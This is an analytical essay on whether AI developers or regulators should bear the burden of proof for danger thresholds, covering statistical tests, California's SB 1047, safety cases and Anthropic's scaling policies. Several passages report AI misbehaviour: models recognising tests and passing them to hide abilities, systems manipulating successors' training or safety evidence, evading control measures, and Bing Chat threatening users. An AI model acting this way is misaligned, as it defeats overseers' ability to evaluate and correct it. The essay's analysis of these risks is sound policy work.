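This reply seems right, but it doesn't remove the judgement about consequences. Whoever writes the rule makes that judgement for everyone who later applies it. The board could also vote or give the decision to one person instead of using a burden of proof.

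Kaplow also supports requiring strong evidence because officials may abuse their powers, and the requirement makes it harder for a government to prosecute its political opponents. If AI regulators might abuse their powers too, that would favour a high standard for proving danger. But a developer that judges its own model also has an interest in the result, which is a reason to make the developer prove safety.

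The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to make value judgments when they test hypotheses, which would include the people who test AI systems. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how certain the Manhattan Project scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

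Scientists can leave more of the decision to others by reporting a probability instead of a verdict. Rudner objected that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the scientist must still judge whether the evidence is strong enough. He was right, but this matters less than he suggested, because decision-makers who are given a range such as "between 10% and 30%" can still weigh the harm from each kind of error themselves. If a tester instead reports that a capability has been "ruled out", the tester has already chosen a cut-off for them, and unless the report states that cut-off, nobody can tell how the tester weighed those harms.

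### Why "no significant effect" does not show safety

Statistical tests can also assign the burden of proof without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer runs a trial, finds that its model had no statistically significant effect on what novices could do, and concludes that the model is safe. The standard test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the model makes no difference. The developer rejects that hypothesis only if results at least as extreme as those observed would be unlikely under it, usually with a probability below 5%. Harmlessness is therefore the default, so anyone who relies on the test is following an evidence-of-danger rule, regardless of the company's policy.

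A small trial can miss even a large effect. Suppose one of ten people succeeds at a task without the model and five of another ten succeed with it. This is a fivefold difference, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 14% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups), so the result is not statistically significant. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes such a result as an absence of evidence for a difference, which is not evidence that there is no difference.

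In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) found the same mistake in projects that repeat earlier experiments. Some counted a replication as successful when neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect, which researchers can almost always achieve by using small enough samples. A developer that needed only a non-significant result would likewise have an incentive to run as small a trial as possible.

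The correct test of safety is an equivalence test, which swaps the usual hypotheses. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large, and the researcher may claim safety only if the data reject it. A small trial puts the developer at a disadvantage, because it is unlikely to reject the null hypothesis even if the system is safe.

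*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a common equivalence test, the "two one-sided tests" procedure, which checks whether an effect lies between a lower and an upper margin. Only the upper margin matters for a danger threshold, because the concern is whether a model makes novices better at building weapons. The researcher checks whether the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. The Active Site trial, whose main interval reached 2.62, would pass with a margin of 3 and fail with a margin of 2.

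Researchers have to choose a margin because they can't show that there is no effect at all. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains that showing an effect is exactly zero would take an infinitely precise estimate, which no amount of data can provide. In a medical example, it suggests tolerating a relative risk of up to 1.25. The people who write the policy should decide how much extra help to a would-be attacker is tolerable, because that is a judgement about consequences, and they should decide before they see the results. Otherwise a developer whose interval ended at 2.62 could choose a margin of 3 to fit the result.

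According to *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, regulators in some fields require evidence for what would normally be the null hypothesis, for example that a new drug works as well as the standard one, or that a native plant has returned to its earlier density. Under the European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, if simpler tests have not excluded a risk from a pesticide, the analysis of later field studies starts from the assumption that the pesticide harms bees. Similarly, an AI developer could use quick tests to clear obviously weak models, then presume that the rest are dangerous.

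Equivalence tests need large samples when success is rare. If about 6% of novices succeed with or without a model, as in the Active Site trial, a study would need roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. That is almost seven times the size of that trial, which cost $1.9 million. (The estimate uses a standard approximation with a 95% interval.)

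### What a run of clean results can show

Sometimes the evidence is a long series of trials without a failure, as when a developer attacks its own safeguards thousands of times and never gets a dangerous answer. Such a record can establish only an upper bound on the failure rate. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f) raised to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives an upper bound of approximately 3/n. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30,000 are needed to support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

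Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that have not appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. It is harder to apply to AI safeguards because the trials have to be independent and resemble real use. If 30,000 attacks are minor variations on 300 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 300 attacks would. Real attackers also look for the weakest point and return to it once they find it. Even a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would let through about 100 dangerous answers in a million attempts.

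Direct testing cannot practically show that the worst outcomes are rare enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so it suits an evidence-of-safety rule. In the paper's example, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing this through direct testing would take 30 million system-years without such an event.

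A developer therefore has to argue indirectly, for example that the model can't do the things a catastrophe would require. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It identifies ways an attacker might use a model, chooses proxy tasks to represent them, and uses the model's scores on those tasks as evidence. The paper sets no numerical limit on risk, because nobody could reliably evaluate one at the time and a number would have made the evidence look more rigorous than it was.

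The same objection applies to a cut-off of 1% for p, since the tests can't measure p that precisely. But a rough estimate is still useful when it is far from the cut-off. If every member of a board puts p between 20% and 40%, the board can tell without a more precise estimate that a 1% standard has not been met.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. A model that recognised a test might hide an ability or refuse a request it would otherwise carry out. In 2026, developers reported signs that some frontier models could tell when they were being tested. Those signs alone do not show that the models behave differently in tests, but they weaken the evidence from a test that finds no dangerous ability.

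Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 10% of the time. A pass is then 9.5 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Now suppose a dangerous model detects the test half the time, and always passes when it does. Its overall pass rate becomes 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10%, or 55%, so a pass is only about 1.7 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

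A reviewer who started with a 50% probability that the system had crossed the threshold would lower it to 9.5% after a pass in the first case, but only to about 37% in the second. If she thought a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, her cut-off would be 10%, so she would let the developer continue in the first case and call for a halt in the second, even though the test result was the same.

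A harder test would barely help. Even if a dangerous model failed whenever it did not recognise that it was being tested, it would still pass half the time, and the ratio would be 1.9 to 1.

Whether more tests would help depends on how recognition works. If a dangerous model has an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, six passes in a row favour safety by more than 19 to 1. But if half of all dangerous models recognise every test of this kind and the other half recognise none, no number of passes can raise the ratio above about 1.8 to 1, because the models that recognise the tests always pass. A developer could then run 30,000 such tests without a failure, satisfy the rule of three and still learn almost nothing about how the models that recognise the tests behave in real use.

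Test recognition weakens failed tests much less than passed ones as evidence. Without recognition, a dangerous model fails 90% of the time and a safe one 5%, so a failure is 18 times as likely from a dangerous model. If the dangerous model recognises half the tests, it fails 45% of the time, and a failure is still 9 times as likely. Test recognition therefore makes it much harder for a developer to prove safety with passed tests. Under an evidence-of-danger rule, the main effect is that more dangers are missed, because a dangerous model now passes this test 55% of the time instead of 10%.

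## The case for requiring evidence of danger before halting

A rule that requires evidence of danger before halting will sometimes let developers continue with systems that have crossed a threshold. Defenders accept this because they think the alternative is worse. They argue that a halt causes large and certain losses, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain. They also argue that governments have regulated most technologies only after harm appeared, that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are too unreliable to justify coercion, that a false alarm makes people doubt later warnings, and that anyone who restricts others owes them a justification. Not all defenders make all of these arguments, and some are much stronger than others.

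### California's 2024 bill

Lack of evidence was a central objection to SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in early 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener (2024) explained in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that developers would have had to test these models for the capability to cause catastrophic harm and, if they found it, take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. They would not have needed a licence or advance approval.

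Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, opposed the bill in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She supported rules against "demonstrable risks" such as discrimination and misinformation, but saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. She cited a paper led by Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist. Eight California members of the House, including Lofgren, then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. According to Government Technology, they expected "very little public safety benefit" from it.

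California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he also said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

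Lofgren was asking for evidence of harm, which is a stricter standard than evidence of danger. A laboratory trial could show that a model helps novices make a virus without anyone being hurt, and Newsom's analysis of capabilities would presumably include such a trial. Danger thresholds exist so that developers can act before a catastrophe, so requiring one as evidence would defeat their purpose. The rest of the case for requiring evidence of danger is easier to defend if test results count.

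Lofgren also objected that no standard test could yet confirm with confidence that a system was able to cause critical harm. Wiener replied that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never legislate. Lofgren's criticism of the bill was fair, but it also applies to a rule that requires evidence of danger. If no test can confirm danger, nobody can meet the burden of proof, and developers may continue regardless of what their systems can do.

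According to Wiener, the bill mainly required developers to look for evidence and act on what they found. A lack of evidence is a poor reason to oppose that requirement. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* instead described the bill as an application of the precautionary principle that would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models to cause harm. Lack of evidence is a stronger objection to a bill like that, because such a bill would come close to requiring evidence of safety.

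### What a halt costs

Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models and that some companies would leave California or withhold their models there. Her example was Meta, which had decided against releasing advanced models in Europe because of European rules. Wiener answered that people had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and been wrong. Moving would not exempt a company either, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. Lofgren's evidence for the economic damage was a forecast and one example, which is less than she asked of people worried about weapons.

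Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan describe a wider set of drawbacks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Keeping nuclear weapons scarce has taken an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. That scarcity was at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish.

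People who want evidence of danger before a halt would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software. These measures work whether or not an attacker used AI, and they don't depend on correctly judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

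This argument is strong against a long halt or a broad ban, but much weaker against delaying a single release for a few weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the US government is not known for the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. If the defences are not ready, a few months' delay could be valuable.

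The certainty of a halt's cost also does little to settle whether to halt. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and would avert a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss. The delay is worth $10 billion on average, ten times its cost. It would cost more than it is worth only if the chance of the loss were below 0.1%.

### Regulating after harm appears

In 2023, some opponents of an AI pause pointed out in online debates that most technologies had begun with few restrictions. Governments let companies sell DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos, and restricted them once people had seen the damage. Until 1938, American law did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe. On this view, anyone who wants to treat AI differently should have to explain why.

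Kapoor and Narayanan add cases in which governments acted too early. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly helped with a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled those restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

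History offers limited reassurance that waiting for evidence of danger is safe. Leaded petrol and asbestos harmed people for decades before governments acted, and governments could learn from the damage only because it built up slowly enough for them to respond. An AI catastrophe might leave no chance to respond. Some steps towards a catastrophe are also irreversible. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas the government could reverse its controls on encryption by lifting them.

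The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in the *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a paper on a later California bill, says that early measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". A halt can also do irreversible harm, for example if it delays a medicine. So the objection to waiting is strongest for steps that can't be undone, such as releasing a model's weights, and weaker for use inside a company, which the company can stop.

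### Unreliable estimates and the duty to justify

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not restrict AI development based on estimates of how likely it is to cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small impacts and extrapolating. Without a comparable model for AI, forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

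Judgements of the danger from AI differ widely, and months of argument in a 2022 forecasting tournament changed few minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures very close to zero.

A good track record on other questions would not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the second never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this changes only about one forecast in 100. The usual logarithmic scoring rule deducts only about 0.01 points for each changed forecast, so the average score falls by about 0.0001 points. Because chance moves the score on any single forecast by about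 0.3 points, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster was worse. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks a hundredfold without it being detectable from the scores.

This argument is convincing for extinction forecasts, but whether a system has crossed a danger threshold is an easier question. Researchers can measure how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, even if the results are noisy. They cannot measure well how likely a catastrophe becomes once a system has crossed the threshold. In the formula, that uncertainty affects L, the loss from a missed danger. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that L is hard to estimate, but it could still be large.

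Unreliable estimates can't justify reassurance either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but they also think nobody can estimate that risk. To argue from uncertainty to a rule that lets development continue, they need a principle about who must justify their position to whom.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People who call for restrictions must therefore defend their risk estimates, which makes the burden of evidence "asymmetric". In a later essay, they set a higher bar for measures that act before any harm has occurred, restrict people who would not be responsible for it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process, though they do not rule these measures out.

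The principle that anyone who imposes on others owes them a justification could apply to developers as well as to those who restrict them. A developer that releases a dangerous model exposes millions of people to a risk they never agreed to. Which side owes more depends on how severe the restriction is and how serious the risk is, so the principle cannot assign the burden of proof without some view of the danger. It works best against heavy restrictions based on remote or poorly understood risks.

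The principle also applies only to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risk forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. A company that halts its own model doesn't coerce anyone, so the principle gives it no reason to wait for proof of danger.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's present view differs from the one that opponents of regulation sometimes took from their earlier work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and plan regular experiments to get early warning of it. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They think slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. They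 want resilience to become central to managing AI risks because it is the most neglected defence. The essay does not say who should bear the burden of proof in a dispute over a threshold, and it does not call for continuing AI development until somebody is hurt.

### False alarms

A low cut-off leads to many false alarms, even when everyone's estimates are accurate. Suppose a regulator halts ten systems, each with a 10% probability of having crossed a threshold. About nine of those halts will be false alarms, although the potential harm from a missed danger may have justified every one. With a 95% cut-off, no more than about one halt in 20 would be a false alarm. If each false alarm makes the public or the industry less willing to act on the next warning, the regulator should add that harm to D, the harm from a false alarm, and halt less readily.

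The size of the loss is unclear. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of alarm a year since the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and thinks the language of these warnings distorts public understanding. Yet Sinha also reports that safety concerns took over the debate about AI in September 2026, after a security incident and a researcher's public resignation. After three years of warnings, people had evidently not learned to ignore the subject, though those who pay attention to a warning may still not agree to a costly halt.

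When it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, people may never find out that an alarm was false. Anthropic did not claim that Claude Opus 4 needed its extra safeguards, so later evidence that the model was harmless would not have contradicted the company. A developer risks its credibility much more by announcing that a model is dangerous than by saying it cannot rule out the danger and is taking a precaution.

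### One company halting alone

Karnofsky's argument about crying wolf concerns a company that halts while its rivals carry on. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains how Anthropic's old policy might have required a halt. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The safeguards for those thresholds included protecting the models' weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

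He thinks such a halt would fail. Outsiders would see no compelling evidence of danger, so most would dismiss it as a false alarm and governments would not act. Some companies not far behind would treat it "as an opportunity rather than a warning". Anthropic would lose its lead, and less careful developers would build the same systems anyway. He allows that a lone halt might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but doesn't want a company to commit to one in advance.

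None of this is an argument for an evidence-of-danger rule that applies to everyone. A law that bound all developers would stop the rivals too, and would not depend on persuading them that the danger was real. Karnofsky himself says he would not want Anthropic to press ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like an alternative. So a person could agree with everything he says about lone halts and still want every developer to prove safety. (If only one country passed such a law, the problem of rivals would return at the level of countries.)

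His forecast of how others would react is plausible, but he does not support it with a case in which a company halted and others ignored it. Giving up on lone halts would also make it harder to pass a law requiring every developer to halt in the grey zone, because lawmakers, as Karnofsky has found, are much more willing to require what companies already do than what no company does. He replies that no frontier company was going to halt alone for long anyway, and that admitting this shows regulators they cannot leave the matter to the companies.

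### Evidence in the developer's hands

Under an evidence-of-danger rule, outsiders must prove that a system is dangerous without being able to examine it fully. The developer has the internal test results and the model without its safeguards, and knows what went wrong in training. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. Bing Chat could hardly hurt anyone, but outsiders would need that kind of information to judge a more capable system.

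A company may also have reason not to write its worries down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. An evidence-of-danger rule adds to this problem. If a developer may continue unless somebody shows danger, a reassuring test result does not change what the developer may do, while an alarming one could force it to stop. The developer may still want to test for other reasons, such as its reputation or its customers' safety, but the rule gives it a reason to test less thoroughly.

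Casper and colleagues also see calls for more evidence as a familiar tactic. They put a passage from the joint letter that Lofgren and other House members sent to Newsom next to statements from a 1965 hearing on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. They quote S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of denial before he turned against it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that the argument suits an industry that wants to avoid regulation, but the argument could still be right about AI, because such an industry can be right that the evidence is weak.

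In 2024, Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 other researchers wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. The principle is reasonable, since a more burdensome precaution needs a higher standard. But Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them. A standard of evidence that nobody can recognise as met would delay action indefinitely. Five of the 17 signatories also had company ties that the article did not list.

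### Disclosure first

Defenders of an evidence-of-danger rule can answer much of this while keeping the rule. The law can make developers produce any evidence they have and still let them continue until somebody shows danger. Both camps support parts of this approach. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers among the points of agreement.

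Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think the same lack of understanding is a reason to adopt process rules. A halt is a substantive measure, so their argument leaves some room for requiring evidence of danger first, even though they criticize "evidence-based policy".

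"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 measures to help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced systems, including those used only internally, and report on their own risk assessments and on serious incidents. Independent assessors would publish their methods and how much access they had, and authorities would see unredacted documents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a developer's records with those of its peers, so keeping poor records would be risky. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions the paper examined (Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US) fully required independent risk assessments.

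These duties would help most when a developer already has the evidence and is keeping it to itself. They would also make it harder for a company to avoid learning about a danger. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the information could lead to stricter regulation later, but only if it persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

If the law only required testing, a developer could comply by running a trial too small to find anything. The law would also have to set the smallest effect that matters and a minimum trial size, and require an independent body to run or check the trial. It would need a penalty that developers could not treat as a business expense, such as barring the release of any model whose developer has not supplied the required evidence. The developer would then bear the burden of production, but anyone who wanted to stop a properly tested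 model would still have to prove that it was dangerous.

Even well-designed disclosure duties leave some disputes open. METR had far more access to Anthropic's data than most disclosure laws would give an outsider, and the Active Site trial was large and carefully run, yet neither settled whether a model had crossed a threshold. When the developer has disclosed what it has and the evidence is still inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome. If the law requires disclosure first and then evidence of danger before a halt, the developer may release the model while researchers look for better evidence.

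## The case for requiring evidence of safety before continuing

Supporters of an evidence-of-safety rule are most concerned with cases where a developer has disclosed everything it has and still nobody can tell whether its system has crossed a danger threshold. They want work to stop until somebody can. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers to show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below a limit the regulator has set. The argument for such a rule has four premises: the harm may be irreversible, the developer knows the most and gains the most, tests miss some of what models can do, and other dangerous industries already have to show safety first.

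### The four premises

Nobody can undo a catastrophe, whereas a developer can usually resume training or release a model later. But a delay is useful only if something changes in the meantime. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system has crossed a danger threshold. Releasing it would do 100 units of harm if it has, and a three-month delay would do 1 unit of harm either way. The expected harm from releasing it now is 5 units. If the delay gives researchers a 60% chance of finding the danger and preventing the harm, it reduces the expected harm by 3 units, which outweighs the 1 unit it causes. If that chance is below 20%, the delay does more harm than it prevents. Irreversibility is therefore a much better argument for a halt in which developers run experiments and build safeguards than for one in which they only wait.

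Some irreversible harm might also go unnoticed at first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the possibility that AI systems used inside a company could manipulate the training of their successors, or the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe. By the time anyone could prove that such a system was dangerous, it might already have influenced the next one. This weakens the argument that a company can safely use a system internally while its safety is in doubt because the company can always switch it off.

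The second premise is that developers know more than outsiders and have different incentives. Outsiders struggle to prove danger when the developer holds the evidence. If the developer has the burden of proof, missing evidence counts against the company that could have produced it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophic loss of control like everyone else but stand to gain much less than a company's employees from faster progress. They would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. The weakness of this premise is that whoever knows the most is also best placed to build a misleading case.

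The third premise is that a test shows only what a particular team got a model to do. Attackers may have more time or better software for running the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) therefore required the company to test models without their safety training, consider the tools a realistic attacker would have, and allow some margin for improvements in the months after testing. Even a careful test gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, and that limit is less reliable when models recognise tests. Under an evidence-of-danger rule, regulators have to treat an undiscovered capability as if it did not exist.

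Wasil and colleagues point out that American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from experience would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. Designers instead combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies into an estimate for the whole plant. AI developers can't do the same, because they can't break a model down into parts with known failure rates.

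Wasil and colleagues regard that ignorance as a reason for more caution, because a poorly understood part of a system is a source of risk. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the Challenger disaster that earlier flights without a catastrophe did not guarantee that the next one would be safe. The comparison shows that governments can reasonably make the operator of a dangerous technology prove its case, but not that AI developers could meet the same standards.

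### What a developer would have to show

Under the affirmative safety proposal, the regulator names categories of risk and sets a probability limit for each. The paper's examples are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper doesn't specify the period these limits cover. If the limit for biological weapons applied to each developer each year, ten developers could together create a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over a decade without any of them breaking the rule.

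*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe while a system is in use. That is 100 times the limit for biological weapons, although Joshua Clymer and David Krueger worked on both papers. These figures are illustrations, but the gap between them shows how much a regulator would still have to decide after giving developers the burden of proof.

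Wasil and colleagues divide the technical evidence into what a model does, how it works internally and how the developer trained it. They also want evidence about the company, including its security and its plans for emergencies. To test whether a developer understands its models' internals, for example, examiners could give it 100 models that behave identically in a set of situations, with an unknown number that follow instructions only when they infer that someone is paying attention. The developer would have to identify those models without relying on their behaviour. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' internals that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, so developers had to rely mostly on behaviour.

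Developers could present their evidence as a safety case. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments in one into four kinds.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | An ability that the testers missed |
| Control | The measures around the system prevent it from causing a catastrophe | A way around those measures |
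| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | Rare inputs or new conditions in which it behaves differently |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | An adviser that is wrong or dishonest |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. If a biology model has too little knowledge to help anyone make a weapon, the developer needs only the first argument. Once the model has enough, the developer has to argue that filters and monitoring will prevent misuse, or that the model will reliably refuse to help.

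A developer with no other safety argument can't rely on deference to AI advisers, because it must first show that the advisers are trustworthy. In its current policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may do much of the research behind future risk assessments, and calls for very high standards of evidence in case those systems have manipulated the research. Clymer and colleagues also rated 16 example arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

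### Why inability arguments stop working

In an inability argument, testers list the ways people, or the system itself, could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they design a proxy task that the model would have to be able to do for that route to work. If the model fails the task even after further training on examples of it, the testers rule out that route. The developer must also argue that the extra training brings out any ability the model has, that the model won't acquire the ability while in use, and that the testers are about as good at finding routes as a real attacker.

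A model's failure on one task is enough to eliminate a route, but the developer needs a failed task for every route. If there are three ways to use a model to obtain a weapon and the model fails the proxy tasks for two of them, the developer has no basis for arguing that the model can't be used for the third.

If the model passes a task, the developer can no longer rule out that route, but nobody has shown that the route works. The task is one of perhaps many things an attacker would need. A model can explain a laboratory technique perfectly to someone who still can't carry it out. Anthropic was in this position once its models passed most of its quick biology tests.

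A model's failure on a harder test is evidence of safety only if an attacker would need the ability the test measures. A model that fails to design a new virus may still be able to help someone make a known one. When a developer has no tests left that measure a necessary ability and are too hard for the model, it has to turn to a different kind of argument, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

### Anthropic's policy from 2024 to 2026

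Anthropic took on the burden of proving safety and then gave up part of it. In October 2024, it replaced its fixed tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. But outsiders can check a score against a published cut-off much more easily than they can check executives' judgement.

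The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that applied when Anthropic released Opus 4 required the company to make a compelling case that it had identified the most important threats, and to provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the skills needed to carry them out. Anthropic also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not bring out those skills, and to forecast how the results might change before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the case succeeded.

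If it failed, Anthropic would apply the stronger safeguards, as it did with Opus 4. A footnote anticipated "a substantial period" in which the company could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

Anthropic then had to make a second affirmative case, that its safeguards met the required standard. If it couldn't, it would restrict the model's release and further training. It could use quicker interim measures if they gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate too, the policy called for withdrawing the model, or for deleting its weights if the problem was security. Anthropic would also pause the training of equally capable models until the required security was in place. A developer following this policy would have to halt only after failing to show either that the model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough.

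Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite turned the "strong argument" for safety into a recommendation for the whole industry. Besides citing the problem of rivals, Anthropic said it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. Karnofsky also wanted the company to feel less pressure to avoid declaring that a model had crossed one.

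Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has the clear lead over competitors described earlier. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay development and release until it could.

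Both commitments depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Anyone invoking them would first have to establish how far rivals had got in their secret research. If that remained uncertain, the commitments would not apply and development could continue. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to do so.

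The earlier promise also had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace back to 2023 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second allowed it to do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

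Critics accused Anthropic of making its promise sound more binding than it was. Williams and Freund were particularly worried that, without the commitment to pause, the company was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. They doubted that there would be the same reaction if the company reported that the risk was unacceptably high but defended the release anyway. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

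Anthropic also dropped a narrower commitment. The 2025 policy required Anthropic, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, to identify the risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend and explain how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The new policy recommends that developers make a strong argument about such risks but no longer commits Anthropic to making one regardless of what its rivals do.

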